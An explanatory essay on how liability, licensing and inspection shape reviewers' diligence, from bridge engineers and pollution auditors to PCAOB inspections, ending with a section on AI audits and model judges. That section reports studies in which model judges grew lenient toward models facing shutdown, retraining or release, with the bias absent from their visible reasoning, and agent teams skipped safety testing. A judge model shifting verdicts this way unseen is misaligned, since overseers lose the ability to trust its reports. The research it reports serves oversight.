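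Louis Berger was not qualified for the job. Florida's transportation department required at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges, and it had turned down the firm's application in 2013. But because of a technical error, the department's website listed the firm as qualified. The NTSB also concluded that the department should have verified the firm's qualifications itself, Construction Dive reported.

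The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and Louis Berger's inadequate review as a contributing factor. The reviewing engineer had sealed the letters and could have lost their licence. But FIGG had chosen Louis Berger, negotiated the price and decided how long the review could take, much as companies choose and pay their auditors.

The $49,000 saving was tiny compared with the harm. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use, the six deaths cost $60 million. Paying the full original fee would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a collapse by even 1 in 1,200. However, the higher fee might not have saved the bridge, because it is unclear whether the original offer covered the joints.

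The deaths might still have been prevented later. Workers heard a loud crack on 24 February as they removed temporary supports, and the damage grew after they moved the span into place. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside the damaged part, and the bridge fell while a crew was doing so, with traffic still passing underneath. According to Construction Business Owner (2019), the NTSB listed FIGG's failure to obtain an independent review of this plan among the contributing failures. The sealed letters covered the drawings, so they did not protect against a bad decision made more than a year later.

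### Unsealed plans in the Merrimack Valley

The gas explosions in Massachusetts on 13 September 2018 involved no engineer's seal. A crew was replacing an old cast-iron gas main for Columbia Gas, a subsidiary of the utility company NiSource. Devices called regulators controlled the gas flow according to the pressure in the old main, which they measured through small pipes called sensing lines. When the crew disconnected the main, its pressure fell, so the regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into a network built for low pressure. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

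The crew had followed its instructions, but the plans mistakenly left out moving the sensing lines to the new main. The field engineer who drew them up had a degree but not yet enough experience to qualify for a licence, and knew little about why the lines mattered. The department that maintained the regulators did not review the project, because the field engineer had not thought it relevant to that department.

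Two months later, the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) urged Massachusetts to end its licensing exemption for utilities. It argued that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission.

That may be right, but it combines two remedies, and the evidence is better for the first. The people most likely to notice the missing step were in the department that maintained the regulators. Two licensed engineers at NiSource already had to review the project and sign off on it, and they missed the problem, although neither was in responsible charge or had to seal anything.

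A seal would have required one engineer to supervise the work throughout and take responsibility for whether the plans were complete. This might have helped, because nobody had brought together what people already knew. A construction leader had emailed colleagues about the need to move the lines, yet signed three reviews of plans that did not mention it. The company's digital maps did not show the lines either. An engineer in responsible charge might have asked about them, but Gillum had that kind of responsibility in Kansas City, and two firms still each left a vital connection to the other.

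The NTSB's 2019 final report was more restrained about seals. It named weak engineering management as the probable cause and said a seal would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans. It also recommended equipment that no single mistake could cause to fail. The danger was not new, since a nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977.

### After the exemption

Massachusetts acted within seven weeks of the NTSB's recommendation. A law signed on 31 December 2018 required a licensed engineer to approve and stamp plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The following year, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities (2019) proposed that the engineer should also direct and supervise the work on complex projects, and know the company's gas network well enough to do so. This proposal addresses what went wrong in the accident better than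 a stamp requirement alone, since the two licensed engineers who signed off had not been supervising the project.

In its *Comments for the Commonwealth of Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities* (2019), the American Gas Association objected that the regulator had not shown that requiring licensed engineers would make gas networks safer. It warned that few licensed engineers know a particular company's network, so plans would pile up, delaying repairs. The draft requirement covered work that connects one pipe to another, and a routine job at a road junction needs at least four such connections on average. The association wanted to start with a short list of riskier projects, such as new compressor stations, and to let experienced people without a licence approve some of the rest.

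The American Gas Association represents the companies that would have to pay for the engineers, but its objection to the evidence was reasonable, because the case for seals rested on one accident and a plausible argument. Delay can also be dangerous if it leaves old pipes in the ground longer. But the association offered no evidence that its alternative was as safe, and the Merrimack Valley plans had come from the kind of in-house process it wanted to rely on.

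The NTSB asked the other exempt states to follow Massachusetts. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quoted remarks complaining that every state requires a licence to cut hair, but many do not require one to design a gas system. This comparison is hardly evidence that licences prevent explosions. The NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reported that 31 governors had received letters. Virginia's engineering board had drafted a change to its law, while Illinois and Maine were still deciding how to respond.

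If some states end their exemptions and others keep them, researchers could compare gas accidents in the two groups before and after the change, as they have done for damage caps. Serious accidents are so rare that this would take many years. If a state averaged one every five years, it would have to go about 15 years without one before the probability of that happening by chance fell to about 5 percent.

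NiSource's own accident record would be even harder to interpret. The company has required seals on complex projects since January 2019, but it also mapped the sensing lines across its low-pressure networks and began installing automatic pressure controls. If its networks have fewer accidents from now on, the new equipment may be a bigger reason than the seals.

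## Does checking reviewers' work achieve more than threatening them?

Lawsuits and licensing boards tend to act only after something has gone wrong, as they did with the Hyatt walkways. Another way to keep reviewers careful is to have someone else promptly repeat a random sample of their finished work. Reviewers then risk being caught whenever they are careless, even if no disaster follows, and the checker can see false alarms as well as misses.

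Reformers can also change who chooses and pays the reviewer. A company that hires its own auditor, or a bridge designer that hires the engineer who checks its plans, can choose a different reviewer next time if it dislikes the findings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on both changes comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

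The regulator could already strike off any auditor who filed an inaccurate report. Auditors also had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could keep the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

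The researchers hired engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors did. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent were above the limit. The auditors' false reports came more from inventing readings than from overlooking pollution.

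The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system in which each factory's auditor was chosen at random and paid a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

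| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Auditors' readings were still slightly lower than the engineers' on average, so the auditors had not become too cautious, as they might have if they had feared punishment only for readings that were too low.

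About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a factory for slightly exceeding the limit but usually did so when readings were more than ten times the limit. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

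They estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would stay in demand even if a central fund paid them. Higher pay without checks would mostly have given auditors more profit for the same invented readings.

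Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, a year before accuracy affected their pay. Their readings then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues attribute this rise to the bonuses, but that assumes nothing else changed at the same time.

The bonuses were also too small to explain honest reporting by themselves. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added about $520 to the cost of an audit. An auditor who invented everything and landed in the lowest pay group would keep $700, while an accurate one in the top group would keep about $530. Auditors probably also feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme. The threat of losing certification had always existed, but the rechecks made it believable.

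Even a modest rate of checking will probably reach an auditor who cheats repeatedly. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has a one in five chance of a recheck, there is an 89 percent chance that engineers will recheck at least one. If a doctor negligently injures ten patients, and each has a 3 percent chance of making a claim, there is only a 26 percent chance of any claim.

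However, pollution is unusually easy to recheck. An engineer can repeat a reading in one visit, but repeating the audit of a multinational could take months. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that any scheme that assigns them to clients should keep each assignment for more than a year. Because the main problem in Gujarat was dishonesty, the experiment provides less evidence about reviewers who are honest but careless.

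### Inspections of American auditors

The PCAOB has adopted only half of this approach. It inspects samples of finished audits, every year at large firms and at least every three years at smaller ones, and publishes a report on each firm. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* points out that auditors may hesitate to report that a client's internal controls are weak, because the client may dismiss them for it.

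The effect of the inspections is hard to measure within the United States because they began alongside the other reforms of 2002 and apply to every auditor of a public company. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group abroad. Auditors of foreign companies with shares listed in the United States are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments did not let its inspectors in.

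Before the inspections began, auditors who would be subject to them did not visibly differ from those who would not. Afterwards, the auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

Because there was no earlier difference, the evidence that inspection caused the change is fairly convincing. But Lamoreaux did not count misses and false alarms separately, so the auditors may only have lowered their threshold for raising an alarm.

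Evidence from investors and lenders suggests that the accounts became more credible. Oversight reached American companies at different times, depending on their financial year, their auditor and the inspection schedule. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these differences to show that share prices responded more strongly to news about profits once oversight had begun. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* reports that companies outside the United States raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of their assets. The effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors.

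The cheaper loans that followed stricter liability may partly reflect lenders' right to sue the auditor for their losses. Inspections give lenders no such right, so the extra capital that followed them is better evidence of trust in the accounts.

### Inspectors and lawsuits together

Auditors in the United States face both inspections and lawsuits, and each could make the other less necessary. The study that tested this, *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, appeared in *The International Journal of Accounting* in 2025. Chen, Moul and Reffett used a model that, leaving out the other influences on an audit, has the form

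quality = a + bL + cR − dLR

where L is litigation risk and R is regulatory risk, the pressure from inspectors. They found that litigation risk and regulatory risk each went with better audits (b and c were positive), but that the two together achieved less than the sum of their separate effects (so d was positive too).

Suppose b is 2, c is 3 and d is 1, and each risk is either 0 or 1. Litigation risk then adds 2 points to quality if auditors face no regulatory risk, but only 1 point if they do. The same term reduces the effect of regulatory risk from 3 points to 2 when auditors also face litigation risk. Chen and colleagues stress only that lawsuits matter less when auditors are worried about inspectors, whom they meet far more often than plaintiffs. They cite a survey in which auditors said they were increasingly concerned about regulators rather than lawsuits.

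The results were similar when the researchers measured quality by restatements, audit fees, or how often companies reported suspiciously small profits.

The main weakness is that nobody can observe either kind of risk directly. Chen and colleagues measured regulatory risk by the deficiencies inspectors had found, and litigation risk by lawsuits against auditors or companies. Both measures can also be signs of bad auditing. Christensen, Lundstrom and Newton (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of PCAOB Inspection Findings Increase Audit Firms' Litigation Exposure?*, also found that bad inspection reports are followed by more lawsuits. If one bad report raises both measures, their effects are hard to separate statistically. The pattern may also mean only that an auditor who is already careful has less room to improve, whatever the source of the pressure.

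Inspections might make lawsuits more effective at encouraging diligence. Grenier, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *PCAOB Inspections and Auditor Liability*, found that an auditor sued over an audit can gain some protection in court if inspectors had examined that audit and found nothing wrong. That would make good work more useful as a defence, although inspectors look at too few audits for most defendants to benefit.

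### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people have to explain how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they are judged only on whether it turned out well. Audit inspectors mostly ask about process. In a lawsuit, the court is also meant to judge the process, but knowing the outcome influences its judgment.

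Most laboratory research favours process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which people who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in failing projects. People who answered only for results had just as much reason to be right but no guidance on how, and the stress may have narrowed their thinking.

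Making people accountable is not enough to improve their judgment. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can save effort by saying it. They must also feel free to abandon what they said earlier.

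Patil and colleagues point out that the experiments suited process accountability unusually well. Participants usually did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any objection. Regulators publish standards, so professionals usually know what their evaluators expect. An auditor may then follow an accepted procedure mainly to have an excuse if the audit fails.

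In a much longer experiment, forecasts were most accurate when people answered only for their accuracy (outcome accountability). For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had 1,850 people spend ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. They scored forecasts by adding up the squared errors for each possible outcome, so giving a 75 percent chance to an event that happened would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Lower scores are better. The pooled forecasts scored 0.28 on average for people who answered for accuracy, 0.30 for those who answered for both and 0.33 for those who answered only for their reasoning.

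Forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more. But half of their rating was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. A habit can be common among good forecasters without improving anyone's forecasts. Inspectors who reward visible signs of careful work face the same problem.

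Forecasters in this experiment learned the answers to about three of their questions a month. Most reviewers wait far longer, and an auditor may go years without seeing a client fail, so they learn little from outcomes, which are mostly a matter of luck. The engineers in Gujarat solved this problem by measuring the right answer within days. Where a checker can establish the truth that quickly, reviewers should probably be judged on their accuracy. Otherwise, questioning them about their reasoning may be the best available check.

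### More work or more paperwork

PCAOB inspectors judge an audit largely from its files, so auditors could satisfy them by writing up the same work more fully. Inspectors would then find fewer deficiencies even though audits had not improved. It is hard to rule this out using inspection results alone.

Evidence from outside the audit files suggests that inspected auditors do more than document their work better. Tidier records alone could not have produced the extra warnings that Lamoreaux found, and an auditor whose client stops manipulating its profits has probably argued with the client about the figures. The restatement results of Chen and colleagues also support this view, though they show only a correlation. Investors' reactions are weaker evidence, because investors cannot see the files and may have trusted the accounts more simply because they had heard that someone was now inspecting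 auditors.

Some of the extra paperwork may be useful too. An auditor who has to write down why an estimate is reasonable may notice that it isn't. Colleagues can also learn from a clear explanation, as the other forecasters did. But no one has measured how much of the extra work auditors do in response to inspections is useful checking and how much is record-keeping for the inspector.

The objection fails most clearly in Gujarat. Engineers there ignored the auditors' paperwork and took their own readings, and the factories ended up polluting less.

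### Keeping the inspectors strict

Checks work only if reviewers cannot predict or influence them. An auditor who knows which files the inspectors will open can polish those and neglect the rest. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reports that the PCAOB and KPMG both dismissed staff after leaked information gave KPMG's auditors an advantage before their annual inspections.

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 percent of the Big 4 audits they inspected in 2025, according to results published in August 2026. The rate had been 26 percent in 2022 and 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. EY's rate fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance would produce such a fall in the overall rate from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued,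 the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent.

The firms may have improved, but the regulator had also changed. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected. The main clue is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date. The article describes this explanation as speculation, and the law keeps the process secret.

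If the PCAOB has become more lenient, we can no longer tell from its deficiency rate whether audits are improving. The engineers in Gujarat had less room for leniency because they were reading instruments and their colleges did not compete for the same factories. But Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

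The directors who hire an American company's audit firm may ask it which findings were in the draft inspection report but not the final one, and the PCAOB's rules allow the firm to answer.

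## How much can AI oversight expect from these incentives?

The evidence on human professionals applies fairly directly to the outside auditors who are starting to examine AI companies and to employees who approve work that AI systems produce. AI models also judge the work of other models, but a model has no savings, licence or career to lose, so the effect of incentives on it has to be tested separately.

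### Auditors for six AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

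The companies have since agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

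Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

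Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had proposed rules for such audits in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have a stake too. The table compares their proposal with the accord.

| | White House accord | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue the auditor? | No new right to sue | Some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice |
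| Who licenses the auditor? | Nobody | A new accreditation programme |
| Who inspects the audits? | Nobody | A body modelled on the PCAOB |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The AI company | Undecided, but with standard terms to discourage shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | The AI company | Undecided; options include insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy |

The accord relies mainly on reputation, and the auditor's client is also the main reader of the audit. Under a voluntary European Union code of practice, developers agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. In return, developers who comply with the code are legally presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. This gives developers a reason to accept an evaluation, but the evaluator has no particular reason to be thorough.

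### What lawsuits and licences could add

Brundage and colleagues worry that liability would make auditors refuse to examine the riskiest AI systems. The Big 4's shift towards riskier clients after StoneRidge supports this concern. An AI company might also sue an auditor whose honest report had lowered its share price. Protecting auditors from such suits should do little to reduce diligence, because the suits discourage criticism rather than carelessness.

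Shielding auditors from lawsuits by people whom an AI system has injured is harder to justify, but the threat of such suits may do little to make auditors more careful anyway. METR, one of the leading assessors, had only about 21 to 50 staff. If an auditor with $10 million in assets approved a system that did $1 billion of harm, it would bear only 1 percent of the harm even if it were certain to be sued and lose everything. Insurance would provide more money for the victims, but it would further shield the auditor from losses unless premiums depended on the quality of its audits. An insurer would have few past claims to use in setting premiums, so it would need to inspect the audits itself.

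The case for licensing AI auditors depends on what the licence requires. Requiring basic training seems to have helped midwives, whereas requiring a fifth year of college reduced the supply of accountants without visibly improving them. Basic requirements might help in AI auditing because the field is new. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time, so strict entry requirements could leave too few auditors. An overseer might also hesitate to take away a licence when there are so few auditors, much as regulators hesitate to close a Big 4 firm.

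Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors sign their findings, and they say that signatures have improved results in financial auditing. The British evidence supports this claim, but the Dutch and American evidence does not.

The evidence for inspection is stronger. Under the proposal, a second auditor could repeat the audit with the same access. This resembles the rechecks that helped make Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. The proposal would also track how often auditors reach the same conclusion, but two auditors who trust a company's own figures can agree and both be wrong.

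### Who pays, and who grants access

Brundage and colleagues think the option of having insurers or regulators pay for audits deserves particular attention, although they do not recommend a payment model yet. An insurer would want to know the true risk, because it would pay for accidents. But it would lose far more from a missed danger than from a false alarm, so its auditors might become too cautious, like doctors who are blamed mainly for missed diagnoses. An auditor paid by the AI company is tempted to be too lenient.

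Changing who pays would not be enough if the company could still deny auditors access. Assessors depend on AI developers for access to future models, which may discourage harsh findings even when someone else pays for the assessment. A court required factories in Gujarat to have an audit every year, whereas the companies in the White House accord take part voluntarily.

Access also limits how much a diligent auditor can find. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels technically impossible for now. Auditors cannot find a problem in records they cannot see, whatever the penalty for missing it, so better access may help them more than stronger incentives.

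An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. Desai describes a new service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). The service combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its agents. Retesting gives the auditor more chances to find problems, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent.

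### Employees who approve AI output

An employee who approves an AI system's reports is in much the same position as an engineer who seals someone else's drawings. If she has eight hours to approve 240 reports and a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can properly check only 24. Threatening to punish her for errors she misses doesn't give her more time, so she will have to approve most reports unread, reject many on slight suspicion or refuse the job. Her employer controls how much time she has, just as the designer of the Florida bridge controlled how much time its reviewer had.

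Under the engineers' rule of "responsible charge", the employee could sign only if she had directed the work and had the power to change it. Her employer could also mix reports with known errors, and others known to be sound, into her normal work. This would measure both her misses and her false alarms, and she would learn about them within days.

### Threats and tips in prompts

Some people threaten AI models or offer them money in the prompt (the written instructions a model receives). *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works, using 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions with ten possible answers each. The prompts included threats to punch the model and offers of tips of up to $1 trillion.

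Neither threats nor tips made a meaningful difference, according to Aktagon's machine-written summary, *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026). However, a prompt written as an email threatening shutdown lowered accuracy on the engineering questions by 11.6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 27.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

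The prompt sometimes changed accuracy on individual questions dramatically, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions it would affect. Someone who tries a threat on a few questions could therefore easily conclude that it works. The models tested are now old, and they were taking exams rather than reviewing anyone's work, so the result is only indirect evidence about model reviewers today.

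### Telling a model judge what follows from its verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models act as reviewers and judge whether 1,520 answers were safe or unsafe. The answers included sound responses, refusals to help, subtly harmful responses and plainly dangerous ones. Each model judged every answer four times, once with neutral instructions and three times with an added sentence describing a different consequence for the model that wrote the answers: low scores would lead to its retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

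The table covers one of the three sets of questions and shows the effect of the warning about retraining. The error rates come from the published shares of answers that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | False alarms on sound answers | Misses on subtly harmful answers | Misses on plainly dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0% → 7.3% | 61.3% → 67.3% | 4.0% → 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.4% → 6.0% | 66.9% → 74.0% | 26.5% → 30.2% |
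| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% → 12.0% | 61.3% → 67.3% | 13.3% → 18.0% |

After the warning, all three judges gave fewer false alarms and missed more harmful answers, as they would if they had only raised their threshold for flagging an answer. The bell-curve calculation used earlier for Taiwan's accountants also suggests that they were about as good at telling harmful answers from sound ones as before. For Qwen, the average suspicion of a subtly harmful answer was 0.99 standard deviations above that of a sound one before the warning and 1.01 after it. The gap went from 0.88 to 0.91 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.79 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.

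Each figure in the table rests on about 150 answers, so a change of six percentage points is only nine answers. Gupta and colleagues found no increase in strictness in 58 of 72 comparisons, but that count includes comparisons with no change. Some of the subtly harmful answers were ambiguous enough that calling them safe was not clearly a mistake.

In most of the results, judges were more lenient when their approval would release a model to millions of people, although sensibly weighing the consequences should have made them stricter. The share of subtly harmful answers that DeepSeek-R1 caught fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent, the largest change in the experiment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so a supervisor who read the reasoning would probably not have noticed the bias.

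This experiment shows that stated stakes can change a model's verdicts, but it tested only consequences for the model under review, not penalties for the judge. The judges were therefore more like an auditor who knows that a warning could put the client out of business than one who fears a lawsuit.

Models are also unaffected by some pressures that influence people. *Judge AI* (2026) found that sympathy for the people involved, which is legally irrelevant but sways human judges, didn't affect how models decided legal cases. It would be risky to assume either that a model responds to pressure as a professional would or that it doesn't respond at all.

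Simple warnings to be careful can backfire too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave six models 300 questions from a test of social bias and 300 from a test of common misconceptions. Strongly worded prompts about misconceptions raised all six models' scores on the misconceptions test, but similar prompts about bias lowered all six scores on the bias test, by between 2.3 and 22 percentage points. The prompts may simply have made the models stricter, which helps only where they had been too lenient.

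### A safety lead for a team of agents

Giving one agent responsibility for safety has produced better results than warnings. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers used five Anthropic models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

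The software test used 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching 95 percent of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms.

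Software from the teams caught fewer cases than software from single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how many percentage points better several changes did than the ordinary team, across all the models. The last column adjusts for whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

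| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either. A safety lead usually helped, though unevenly across the models, and a lead combined with a specification worked most reliably.

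The project manager told one coder, the lead, to make sure the finished software was safe and allowed it to change any file. Nobody threatened the lead with a penalty, so this is evidence about assigning a task. Most of the gain was associated with more testing and repair, which the ordinary teams had often skipped. A lead that feared punishment but could not change the other coders' files might have achieved much less.

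The explanation is less certain than the improvement. The model that read the agents' transcripts to record who had tested or fixed what already had the results of each run, which could have biased its reading. In a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and specification together again helped most, but testing and fixing explained the results less well. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

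### Counting a model's misses and false alarms

The safety score in the sepsis task counts only missed cases, so software that treated everyone would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for treatment. Srinivasan and colleagues think the written specification raised scores this way, since it made agents more cautious without making them test more. The safety lead's teams did test more, but they may then have fixed the software by making it treat more people.

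The cost figures can help separate the two. Suppose the software catches all 28 sepsis cases at an average cost of $2,250. It must have treated 50 patients, including 22 false alarms among the 72 patients without sepsis. If a safety lead helps a team catch more cases without treating more patients who don't have sepsis, the team has become better at telling who has it.

The effect of incentives is much easier to study in model reviewers than in auditors. Researchers can give the same model the same work with and without an incentive, and can include as many known defects as they like. Chang, by contrast, had to draw conclusions about Taiwan's sued accountants from 29 failing companies.

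The results may not last, however, because companies regularly replace their models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found from 14,882 judgments that a new model judge can differ from the old one in severity, in how well it distinguishes good work from bad, or both. It recommends testing each new judge on a fixed set of examples before relying on its scores. Adjusting the scores is enough if only the judge's severity has changed, but no adjustment will make it a usable reviewer if it can no longer distinguish good work from bad.
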